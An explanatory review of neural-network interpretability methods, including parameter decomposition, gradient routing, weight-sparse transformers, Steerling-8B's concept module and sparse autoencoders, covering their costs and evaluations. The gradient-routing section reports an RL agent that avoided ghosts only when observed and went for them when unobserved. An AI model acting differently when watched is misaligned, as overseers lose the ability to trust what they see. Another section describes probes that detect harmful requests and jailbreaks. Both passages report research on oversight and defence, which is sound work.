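The main alternative to VPD is the transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts a layer's output from its input as a sum of a few learned entries. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the neuron blocks in all four layers at once and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. With each method trained in its usual way, VPD harmed prediction less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting them.

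The comparison was slightly unfair because VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train on each layer's output. When the team trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD's lead disappeared. A transcoder with 16 active entries per layer raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

But those transcoders worked only under the conditions they were trained in. Each one can receive either the original model's activations or activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders. Transcoders trained on clean activations raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when given activations with errors, and those trained on activations with errors raised it by 1.6 to 2.2 when given clean ones. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 throughout. The transcoders probably depended on their training conditions because they had learned to compensate for one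 another's errors, which improves the score without matching what the original layers do.

The two methods also responded differently to extra capacity. A larger transcoder dictionary tends to split one broad feature into several narrow ones, so the number of features depends largely on the dictionary size the researcher chose. When the team gave VPD between half and four times the usual number of parts, 6,500 to 7,000 of them were active at least once in a million tokens each time. This is some of the best evidence that VPD's parts reflect the model. These counts come from one language model, but the team reports the same pattern in its toy models and in the model trained on simple stories.

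VPD can also divide attention layers, which transcoders have handled badly. In the second layer, one pair of parts makes the model attend to recent tokens across several heads. Both parts are active almost all the time. Removing the query part of the pair sharply reduced that attention, while removing other query parts had little effect. A commenter on Bushnaq and colleagues' post about the paper says that the method would have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token.

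### Scaling further

The announcement of VPD, which LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) carried in May, called parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". Vigouroux and Sharkey are more cautious in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, though Sharkey also worked on VPD. They say that scaling parameter decomposition is costly, risky and requires vast compute. The estimate above supports them. If the importance network had to stay eight times as large as the subject model, explaining a model with 8 billion weights would mean training a network with 64 billion.

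Vigouroux and Sharkey propose a version of parameter decomposition that looks only for the parts that process chosen inputs, from a single prompt to a large subtask, and leaves all other data to one complicated catch-all part. Christensen and Smith used two sentences in a similar way, but without a catch-all part for the rest of the model.

In September, *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) introduced a different method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). It keeps the rank-one form but ties each part to a feature in the model's activations, of the kind a sparse autoencoder finds, so that the part is active exactly when the feature is. ASPD also trains on the output of the matrix being decomposed, whereas VPD infers what an early matrix does from changes in the model's final output. That signal passes through every layer in between, which makes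 it less useful in deep models.

The abstract says that this makes decomposition scalable, and cites a demonstration on Qwen-3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights. The experiments decomposed one matrix in each of three models, GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. They show that the method can handle a matrix deep inside a large model, but not that all the matrices in such a model can be decomposed together, as Bushnaq and colleagues did with their smaller model.

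On Gemma-2-2B, ASPD had a large advantage over VPD. A language model was given four texts that activated one part and one that activated a different part, and had to pick the odd one out. It was right 62 per cent of the time for ASPD and 20 per cent for VPD, which is no better than guessing. VPD improved when Cao and colleagues added their local training signal, but remained behind ASPD. VPD was designed to decompose a whole model at once, so its failure on a single matrix may be weak evidence of how it would do on a complete decomposition of Gemma, which nobody has reported.

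ASPD also drops two of the original four properties, VPD's requirements that the parts sum to the weights and that the output survive the removal of unneeded parts. Cao and colleagues tested both requirements and dropped them after finding mixed or harmful effects on their scores. Those requirements rule out the lookup table. Without them, the parts only have to reproduce what the matrix does on typical inputs. Cao and colleagues say a transcoder is a special case of their formulation, so ASPD may share the weaknesses that Bushnaq and colleagues found in transcoders.

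### Checking the parts without a known answer

| Requirement | APD, toy models | VPD, four-layer model | ASPD, single matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts sum to the weights | Trained towards it | Guaranteed by a leftover part, which training keeps small | Dropped |
| Few parts per input | Number fixed in advance | 205 on average | 32 on average, fixed in advance |
| Simple parts | Penalty on rank | Rank one, with a penalty on frequent use | Rank one |
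| Unneeded parts removable | All at once | Random and adversarial combinations | Dropped |
| Match with expected mechanisms | 0.996 to 0.998 | Not available | Partial, from an earlier circuit study |

The methods up to and including VPD kept all four properties as the work moved to a language model, and the requirement on removal became much stricter. However, a decomposition could have all four properties and still be wrong. On toy models, the researchers could catch this by comparing the parts with the mechanisms they expected, but for the four-layer model they had to rely on several indirect checks.

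One is whether people or language models can make sense of the parts. When a language model had to pick out the odd text, VPD's parts did about as well as ordinary transcoders, provided the team ignored activations of very low importance. But readable parts need not be the ones the model uses, and dictionary entries from random networks have also scored well on tests of this kind.

Editing the weights by hand is more demanding, because the researchers have to predict what a change will do. Bushnaq and colleagues found a part that was active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiley. They replaced its writing direction with the one that makes the model predict the letter "o", so that emoticons would turn into surprised faces. The edit worked without further training and had limited effects elsewhere. For comparison, they trained small sets of added weights to make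 the same change. With 10 training examples, the added weights disturbed neighbouring text less than the hand edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, they disturbed both less. The team says it picked a favourable case, since the model had several parts devoted to emoticons. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project that fine-tuned the same model through selected parts, offers a little more support. It reports that performance improved immediately on switching to the single part whose label mentioned only German.

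The nearest equivalent to the toy-model score compares decompositions of the same model from different seeds, again using the average cosine between each part and its best match. VPD scored 0.48 for writing directions and 0.52 for reading directions, against about 0.13 for untrained parts. Ordinary transcoders scored 0.81 when each covered one layer, and 0.61 when their entries could write to several layers. Transcoders trained on the final output scored 0.44 and 0.35, so VPD's training objective may account for much of its variation between seeds. Repeating the decomposition with a new seed will give a substantially different set of parts.

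Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters. They suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions, so runs with different seeds could disagree without any of them being wrong. The high scores on toy models would then depend on those models being special in having a single correct decomposition. If the language model also has only one, most of these runs must have missed much of it. The existing experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities.

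Cao and colleagues had a partial substitute for a known answer. Earlier researchers had worked out how GPT-2 small completes sentences that mention two people and repeat one of the names, where the model should predict the other name. Without using that work in training, ASPD found parts that correspond to several of its steps, including spotting the repeated name and copying the remaining one. The substitute is only partial because the earlier account came from experiments on the model and could itself be incomplete, but it was produced independently of ASPD. Bushnaq and colleagues had no independent account of their four-layer model, because they trained it themselves and nobody had studied it before.

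## Methods built into training, where every test is a new run

Bushnaq and colleagues trained their language model once and then fitted at least ten decompositions to it. Methods that change training can't reuse a trained model this way because they act while the weights are forming, so every variant and every control needs a new training run. But they let the researcher give the network a readable structure instead of searching for one afterwards, which Barez and colleagues class as interpretability by design.

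### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, every example can adjust every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let the researcher choose which parts of a network learn from which examples. During the backward pass, gradient routing multiplies the gradient, which determines how each weight changes, by a mask m at chosen points. The mask is usually 0 or 1, and its value depends on the example. In code, it replaces an activation a with

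m a + (1 − m) stop(a),

where stop keeps the value of a but blocks the gradient. The two terms always add up to a, so the prediction doesn't change. Only the first term carries a gradient, which is m times its usual size. Every part of the network therefore contributes to every prediction, but a neuron whose mask is 0 learns nothing from that example.

The first experiment used an autoencoder for MNIST, a network that compresses each image into 32 numbers and then reconstructs it. Cloud and colleagues trained the first 16 numbers only on the digits 0 to 4 and the other 16 only on 5 to 9. A penalty on the size of the numbers discouraged each half from responding to the other half's digits. To test the split, the team trained a separate decoder on only the second half. It reconstructed the digits 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The result hardly varied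 over 20 training runs.

Leaving digits out of the training data would not have kept information about them out of the code, because an ordinary autoencoder trained on only five of the digits can also reconstruct the other five with little error. The researchers didn't know how the network would encode the information, but they knew in advance where it should end up, which gave them a clear test of success.

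Every image in the digit experiments had a label, so later experiments tested the method with incomplete labels, which are more realistic. The team trained transformers with 28 million weights on simple children's stories and tried to remove the ability to predict stories about forests and trees, which made up a fifth of the data. They added neurons, routed selected words from the forest stories to them during training, and deleted those neurons afterwards. When only some of the forest stories had labels, this removed more of the ability than filtering out the labelled stories and training from scratch. When all of them had labels, filtering made the ability hardest to recover through later retraining. Routing also made the model worse at predicting the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed.

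Cloud and colleagues explain the advantage with a hypothesis they call absorption. Once the extra neurons have learned something useful about forests, they also help to predict the unlabelled forest stories. This lowers the error on those stories, so training pushes the rest of the network less strongly to learn the same thing. A result from a model with 303 million weights fits this account. The team routed only the word "California" to a single number in the model's activations, and that number also came to promote words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento".

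The largest test used a model with 0.7 billion weights and routed 20 words related to virology to a small group of neurons. Deleting the group raised the prediction loss on hazardous-biology texts by 1.69, but it raised the loss on ordinary web text by more, 1.94. The loss on biology rose more than the loss on ordinary text only after the team had repaired the model with some ordinary text and then retrained it on two of the biology texts. The loss was then 0.18 above its starting level on biology and 0.03 above on ordinary text. Leaving out the 20 routed words barely changed the biology figure, so the model had also become worse at predicting other words in those texts. The difference between biology and ordinary text is modest, and it comes from one model.

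Cloud and colleagues tested control over behaviour in a reinforcement-learning experiment. An agent moved around a five-by-five grid, where it was meant to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. The trainer could see which one the agent had reached only some of the time, and the agent could tell when it would be observed. With ordinary rewards, the agent learned to avoid ghosts when observed and to head for nearby ones when unobserved. The researchers instead routed observed successes to one subnetwork and observed failures to another, then used only the first. With 5 per cent of outcomes visible, this method did about as well as the others did with 30 per cent.

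The digit experiment showed that routing can put information in a chosen place, and later experiments showed that it can work with partial labels and affect an agent's goals. None of them gives a way to predict how well routing will separate information in a larger model. The results are also sensitive to which data the researcher routes, where it goes and how strong the masks are. Trying one combination of these choices takes seconds on digits but requires a new pretraining run in a language model.

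### Distillation after unlearning

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that removing an ability from a finished model has only a shallow effect, and that lasting removal requires repeating much of the training. Starting from a finished model therefore saves less compute than it seems to.

In their language experiments, they trained a model with 100 million weights on 2 billion tokens, half English and half Korean, and then aimed to remove its Korean. As an ideal comparison, they also trained a model on the English alone. In one experiment, they trained the bilingual model until its outputs almost exactly matched the English-only model's in both languages. It then seemed never to have learned Korean, but with brief training on Korean text it relearned the language much faster than the English-only model could learn it. A randomly initialised network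 that had been trained to imitate the same outputs was about as slow as the English-only model. The two imitators behaved alike before the Korean training, so the difference in speed must come from the weights they started with.

The ideal comparison model isn't available in practice, so Lee and colleagues repeated the test with teachers made by three existing unlearning methods. Distillation, which trains a fresh network to imitate a teacher, made all three more resistant to relearning. It helped less when the teacher was poor. In a version of the experiment that removed multiplication and division, the weakest teacher kept 62 per cent accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80 per cent for the best.

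By the 6ND formula, pretraining the bilingual model took about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, some three million times as much as the digit classifier priced earlier. The team's digit experiments had given it a reason to expect success, but they could not show how much retraining a language model would need. To find out, the team gave the student a partly damaged copy of the teacher's weights:

starting weights = (1 − α) × teacher's weights + αβ × random noise.

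With α = 0 the student starts as a copy of the teacher, and with α = β = 1 it starts from scratch. Values in between need less training than starting from scratch but make the student less resistant to relearning. At its strongest setting, the method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the compute. The team compared 11 values of α, each of which needed its own distillation run.

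### Weight-sparse transformers

Each neuron in an ordinary transformer connects to thousands of others, which makes the model's computation hard to trace. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a way to remove almost all of these connections during training. After each training step, the program keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

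The team trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do it with every other part frozen at its average activation. At equal loss on ordinary code, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense one. When the team deleted only the circuits, performance on the tasks collapsed.

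The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. Each of the three circuits studied by hand took a researcher roughly a day to explain.

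To detect whether a list sits inside another list, a sparse model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. The team predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model treat a nested list as unnested. The full sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is some of the better evidence that a mechanism found in a sparse model can also exist in a dense one, though it concerns a single simple task.

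#### What sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability. One reason is that training must compute a gradient for every weight to decide which ones to keep, even though most of the weights are zero. Another is that GPUs are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, which scattered nonzero weights don't form. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second when it multiplies solid blocks, and about 60 trillion on everything else. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but argue that even purpose-built chips could not make sparse models as efficient as dense ones, because wiring each weight separately takes up space on the chip.

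If the same penalty applied to the GPT-2-grade model that costs $48 to train, a sparse equivalent would cost $4,800 to $48,000. For Puro-2B, the range would be $690,000 to $6.9 million. Running several seeds and controls would multiply these costs again.

Results on small models are mixed on whether larger training runs are worth the money. Making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved its predictions and simplified its circuits, which is a reason to try larger models. However, the team struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text also improved prediction but generally made the circuits larger. A researcher therefore can't assume that a bigger budget will produce a more interpretable model. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that the findings don't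 guarantee that the approach will extend to more capable systems.

#### Bridges to dense models

One way around the cost of training is to use a small sparse model to explain an existing dense model. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a fixed dense one, with a pair of translators, called a bridge, before every attention and neuron block. One translator converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other does the reverse. During training, they also ran hybrids that switch from one model to the other partway through, and adjusted the sparse model until the hybrids' predictions nearly matched the dense model's. This makes the sparse model less likely to reach the same answers through steps unrelated to the dense model's.

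The team tried this on a four-layer dense model. They found the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, changed it from double to single, and passed the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both results are preliminary. Bridges also require training a new sparse model for each dense one, so the team suggests using them in a frontier model only for a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception.

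#### An outside test of individual weights

OpenAI released the sparse models, so other researchers could study them without paying for training. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a person can understand a single nonzero weight across all the text a model handles, not only within one circuit. They set the weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. The rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least three-quarters of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most a quarter. Rules that applied to more than half of all positions didn't count.

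| Subject model | Passes on the text used to write the rule | Passes reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| A second sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense version of the second model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The last column uses ten fresh samples of text. These figures do not match the paper's abstract, which gives a range of 12 to 31 per cent for the sparse models. The second and third rows are the fairest comparison, because those two models have the same architecture and training data and differ in whether training forced the weights to be sparse. Sparsity made about six times as many weights interpretable. But even in OpenAI's model, 85 per cent of the sampled nonzero weights failed the strict test, so finding small circuits for chosen tasks is not the same as understanding the whole network.

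Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also show how much a lenient test can inflate a method's score. On the text used to write the rules, Pythia-70M seemed about a third as interpretable as OpenAI's model. On new text, Pythia's score fell almost to zero.

### Steerling-8B and its concept module

Sparse training constrains the connections inside a network. Guide Labs, the developer of Steerling-8B, constrained only the last step before the output, which is far cheaper. In most language models, the final layer's activations h go straight to the part that scores each possible word. Madsen and colleagues inserted a concept module that rewrites them as

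h = k + u + ε.

The first term, k, is a weighted sum of directions for more than 33,000 named concepts. The second, u, is a similar sum over about three times as many unnamed concepts that the model learns during training. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. The score for a word y is the product of h with a fixed vector for that word, so it splits exactly into a part from each term. A user can therefore see how much each named concept raised or lowered a word's score.

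The team automatically labelled each passage of the training text to teach the model the named concepts. One training penalty applies to wrong concept predictions, another trains the unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones miss, and a third applies when the two groups carry the same information. The module makes up only about 4 per cent of the 8-billion-weight model.

The split is exact only from the concepts onwards. It doesn't explain how the transformer below, which does nearly all the computation, determines which concepts are present. In this respect, the module explains less than a sparse circuit, which traces a behaviour back to the input.

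### Forecasting a large run from small ones

Steerling-8B's pretraining took 161,000 GPU-hours, too much to repeat for every design choice. Madsen and colleagues trained small models across three orders of magnitude of compute to find out how the concept module behaves as models grow. These were ordinary next-word models and diffusion models, which learn to fill in masked words, each with and without the module. Each of these four families had four compute budgets. At each budget, the team trained four to six models that divided the compute differently between model size and amount of training text, for a total of 64 to 96 models.

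To forecast the loss of a larger model, they fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where N and D are again the numbers of weights and training tokens. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it sees more text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The fit uses the small runs to estimate E, A, B, a and b. The researcher then puts in the planned values of N and D and reads off the expected loss.

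The formula predicted a loss of 2.61 nats for Steerling-8B, and the trained model reached 2.72. The gap of 0.11 nats means that the model gave each correct masked word about 10 per cent less probability, on average, than the formula predicted. A straight line through the best small models on logarithmic axes would have predicted 2.25, a much larger error, largely because of the smallest models. In a model with 10 million weights, the concept module makes up 89 per cent of the total, which leaves little capacity for language. Those models did unusually badly, which made the improvement with size look steeper than it was.

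An accurate forecast also doesn't show that the constants are right. The fitted value of E was 1.94, but its 90 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 2.47. Many combinations of constants fit the small runs almost equally well, but they would give different predictions for models much larger than Steerling-8B.

#### The interpretability metrics

Madsen and colleagues forecast four measures of interpretability in two ways, one using total compute alone and one using model size and training text separately.

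| Metric | Better when | Forecast from compute | Forecast from size and text | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss: errors in detecting named concepts | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Concept contribution: share of the output from named and unnamed concepts | Higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Concept alignment: match between a concept's name and the words it promotes, from 1 to 5 | Higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |
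| Independence loss: overlap between named and unnamed concepts | Lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |

The first three metrics came out close to both forecasts. Madsen and colleagues say the fourth beat its prediction, which is true of the forecast from compute. But the overlap was two and a half times too high by the forecast from size and text, which had fitted the small diffusion models better, explaining 94 per cent of the variation in this metric compared with 75 per cent for the compute forecast. Because the same result can count as a success or a failure depending on the formula, a team that wants to use a forecast as a pass test has to choose the formula before it sees the large model's results.

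The final column, however, describes the model after an extra phase of training on 150 billion tokens with a changed recipe. During the main run, the independence loss rose sharply in the last third and peaked at about 2.7, worse than either forecast. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise partly to a training schedule that masked more and more of the text, and partly to gradually withdrawing the correct concept labels that had been guiding the model. They had seen no sign of the problem in small tests.

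The masking schedule also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In tests on models with about 1 billion weights, the schedule had produced slightly lower loss than a uniform one, so the team adopted it for the main run. About halfway through that run, the MMLU score began to fall, and it eventually lost about a quarter of its peak value. Later, the team trained copies of the finished model on 10 billion more tokens each. With uniform masking, the score rose from 0.298 to 0.416, but with heavy masking it fell to 0.280. The harm didn't show up in the small tests because it came from a long stretch of heavy masking, which a short run doesn't include.

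#### Who chose the metrics

Guide Labs designed the module, chose the four metrics and reported the results. Training directly reduces two of the metrics, concept loss and independence loss, and indirectly encourages a high concept contribution. Good scores on these three show that training met its objectives, which is necessary but not sufficient for the model to be understandable. Concept contribution also counts the unnamed concepts, so a high value doesn't mean a reader can interpret most of the output. The team could have set concept contribution to 1 by removing the residual, but the model would then have predicted text less well.

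Another reason concept loss is hard to interpret is that it averages over all 33,000 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. If a passage has ten of them, a module that ignored the text and gave every concept the same low probability would score about 0.003, not far from Steerling-8B's 0.002. The close match with the forecast is therefore weak evidence of how well the module detects the few concepts that are present.

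Alignment is the most informative of the four because no training penalty targets it directly, but a language model produces the ratings. The team did check a related task with people, who rated the automatic concept labels at least as highly as labels written by other people.

None of the metrics measured whether a user could control the model through its concepts, which was one of the main reasons for building the module. When Madsen and colleagues tried this on a late checkpoint, adding a concept's direction brought the concept into the text slightly more strongly than asking for it in the prompt did (1.07 against 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 2). But the quality of the writing was lower, at 0.97 compared with 1.59 for prompting, and about a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. Training had not included such interventions, so they added a phase for them afterwards. They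 could have found this problem on a small model if their early tests had included steering.

### Deciding whether to pay for the next run

| | Gradient routing | Weight-sparse transformers | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence from small runs | Whether information stays in the chosen part | How circuit size changes with loss and model size | Numerical forecasts of loss and four metrics |
| Largest model trained | 0.7 billion weights | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 8 billion weights |
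| Main uncertainty about a larger run | How much other ability the deletion destroys | Whether circuits stay readable | Whether the recipe holds up over a long run |

A yes-or-no test like the one for gradient routing is most useful at the start, when researchers are deciding whether to drop the idea. It can't justify a very expensive run, because it doesn't estimate what the money will buy. Gao and colleagues' measurements come closer to justifying one, since they show how much predictive performance researchers lose for each gain in simplicity. The penalty is at least a hundredfold and problems already appear at tens of millions of nonzero weights, but the team still hopes to build bridged models for narrow tasks and sparse models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

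A numerical forecast is the best basis for committing to an expensive training run, but only for quantities that the small runs measured, and only if the recipe stays the same. The sweep needed dozens of models, which makes sense before a run of 161,000 GPU-hours but would be wasteful before a $48 one. It also provided controls, because Madsen and colleagues could train small models with and without the concept module. They found that the module had little effect on how loss scaled. At 8 billion weights, they compared Steerling-8B with other developers' open models, which had used 2 to 16 times as much compute, and it came within about 10 per cent of their average benchmark score. Those models also differ from it in data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the module's effect on performance. Training a matched model without the module would have taken roughly another 161,000 GPU-hours.

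Researchers can also reconsider whether to continue a training run while it is under way. Madsen and colleagues saved a checkpoint and ran their benchmarks every 50 billion tokens, so they could see MMLU scores falling with about half of the compute still unspent. They expected the scores to recover and let the run finish. If they had set a rule beforehand, such as pausing when a benchmark falls for several checkpoints in a row, they could have tested a different masking schedule on a copy of the model. A test of 10 billion tokens would use less than 1 per cent of the main run's compute.

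## Starting from a large model that is already trained

A researcher who downloads a trained language model can try a method on it without paying for a training run, so training costs no longer force the work to start with digit recognition. The researcher still has to fit the explainer, produce and store the activations it trains on, and work out what its parts mean. Sparse autoencoders are the best-documented case. Anthropic took them from a one-layer transformer to a commercial language model in eight months, and most of the careful comparisons with simpler methods came later.

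### Storing more features than dimensions

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced in networks small enough to draw. The input x is a list of n invented features. Each one is zero most of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a smaller number of dimensions and then tries to recover it:

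h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. Training minimises the squared error on each feature, weighted by the importance the researchers assigned to it.

A network with a single dimension can store two features in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1) and b = 0. If only the first feature is present, with value 0.8, then h = 0.8 and Wᵀh = (0.8, −0.8). ReLU replaces the negative number with zero, so the network recovers both values exactly. If the second feature is also present, with value 0.3, then h = 0.5 and the network returns (0.5, 0), which is wrong for both. But if each feature is present in 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the other, both are present in only one in 10,000 inputs.

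Elhage and colleagues trained a small ReLU network to store five features in two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them in overlapping directions. A version without ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions. The same pattern appeared with 80 features and 20 dimensions.

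Because the researchers had chosen the features, they could be sure that the overlap was not an artefact of their analysis. They called it "very unclear" what would generalise to other networks. Their result made it reasonable to look for superposition in language models, but nobody had a list of a language model's features to check the results against.

### How a sparse autoencoder is fitted

A sparse autoencoder works in the opposite direction, from a layer's activations, now called x, to a longer list of features. Entry i of its dictionary has a detecting direction e_i, an offset c_i and a writing direction d_i. Its strength on a given token, and the reconstruction of the activations, are

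f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + c_i)

x̂ = b + Σ f_i d_i.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained their autoencoders to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖d_i‖.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises heavy use of the dictionary, with λ setting the balance. The second term includes the length of d_i because the autoencoder could otherwise halve every f_i and double every d_i, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

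Neither term measures whether a person can interpret an entry or whether the subject model uses it. Researchers have to check both afterwards.

### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

In their early work, Bricken and colleagues used toy models with known answers, then moved to a one-layer transformer. They expected this small model to have fewer features, so a dictionary that took little compute to train might cover them all. A single layer also affects the output almost linearly, so they could read off which words each feature made more likely. They acknowledged that this near-linearity also made the results less likely to carry over to deeper models.

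The researchers fitted dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries to 8 billion activations and closely studied one with 4,096 entries. One of its features responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 per cent of the text but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was active. A second transformer, trained with a different seed, had a feature whose activity correlated with this one at 0.91. When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with this dictionary's reconstruction of them, the model kept 79 per cent of the layer's contribution to predicting text. With the largest dictionary, it kept 94.5 per cent.

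One member of the team scored samples from 162 features and neurons for readability, without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

Templeton and colleagues then applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model in 2024, and fitted three dictionaries.

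| Dictionary entries | Never active in 10 million tokens | Entries still in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | About 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary had 32 times as many entries as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many entries in use. In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

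The features were more abstract than those of the one-layer model. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. Another responded to insecure code, and when the team set it to five times its highest observed value, the model wrote a program with a memory error. This shows that some features affect behaviour as their labels suggest. The team noted that it hadn't shown any of the features to be useful for safety.

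### What the explainer costs

The autoencoder has a detecting direction and a writing direction for each entry, so its number of weights is about twice the number of entries times the layer's width. The formula C = 6ND gives the compute needed to fit it. The table assumes 8 billion activations, two bytes for each stored number and the speed that Steerling-8B reached on A100s. Gemma 2 9B is a Google language model with about 9 billion weights and layers 3,584 numbers wide.

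| Subject model | Dictionary entries | Explainer weights | Fitting | Stored activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer | 4,096 | 4.2 million | 34 minutes | 8 terabytes |
| One-layer transformer | 131,072 | 134 million | 18 hours | 8 terabytes |
| Gemma 2 9B, one layer | 131,072 | 940 million | 5 days | 57 terabytes |

For Gemma, producing the activations takes more compute than fitting the autoencoder. Running 8 billion tokens through the first half of the model takes about eight days at the same speed. Teams that want several autoencoders for one layer therefore have good reason to store and reuse the activations, if they have the disk space.

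Compute and storage needs add up when researchers want to cover a whole model. Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, has more than 400 sparse autoencoders in its main release. Making it took over a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3, or roughly as much as training Steerling-8B, and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers models of up to 27 billion weights and required about 110 petabytes of storage. Anyone can download both collections, so most researchers now don't need to train either the subject model or the explainer.

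Even these collections are incomplete. In a passage that DailyAI quotes, Anthropic estimated that finding all the features in every layer would take much more compute than training the model had. Researchers can start explaining a large network with little compute if it is already trained, but a complete explanation could still take more compute than a new training run.

Researchers can also stage work on a trained model by starting with small autoencoders, since large ones take a lot of compute to train. Templeton and colleagues kept the subject model fixed and first trained a range of smaller autoencoders on it. They found that the loss fell predictably as compute increased, and they used this trend to decide how long to train an autoencoder with a dictionary of 34 million entries.

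Interpreting the features is harder to scale. Bricken and colleagues considered having a language model predict every feature's activity from its description, which they estimated in 2023 would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for 100,000 features and one text of 4,096 tokens. Finding the relevant features also takes work. When Claude 3 Sonnet had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, one of the five features that most affected its answer represented the Los Angeles Lakers. That feature was only the 70th most active, so researchers had to search by effect on the answer instead of by activity.

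### Tests against simple baselines

In April 2024, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind listed scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models as one of its two main goals. Researchers at the time usually measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed its input with a given number of active entries. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, few studies had compared the method with standard alternatives on a practical task.

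Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published such a comparison in 2025. The task was to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. The baseline was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations, with weights learned from labelled examples. The alternative probe used only a few dictionary entries. The team expected a probe built from a few meaningful concepts to rely less on accidental patterns in the training data, and so to work better on unfamiliar prompts.

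The training set had 4,046 examples. The hardest test used different datasets and two jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. A jailbreak is wording designed to get a model to comply with a harmful request. The test also included prompts that only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

Given one harmful and one harmless prompt from the unfamiliar set, the linear probe ranked them correctly more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A probe using a single dictionary entry couldn't fit the training data. Probes using about 20 entries fitted it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed about half the gap.

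Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations. The probe's score, where 1 is perfect, fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder had lost information relevant to harmful intent, and its average reconstruction error did not show what was missing.

Failure on one task isn't enough to reject a method. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the concepts the model uses, in which case even a perfect dictionary would do badly. The dictionary also helped the team fix its data. An entry that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two classes, because only the harmless examples contained questions. Without that discovery, the linear probe might have learned the same shortcut.

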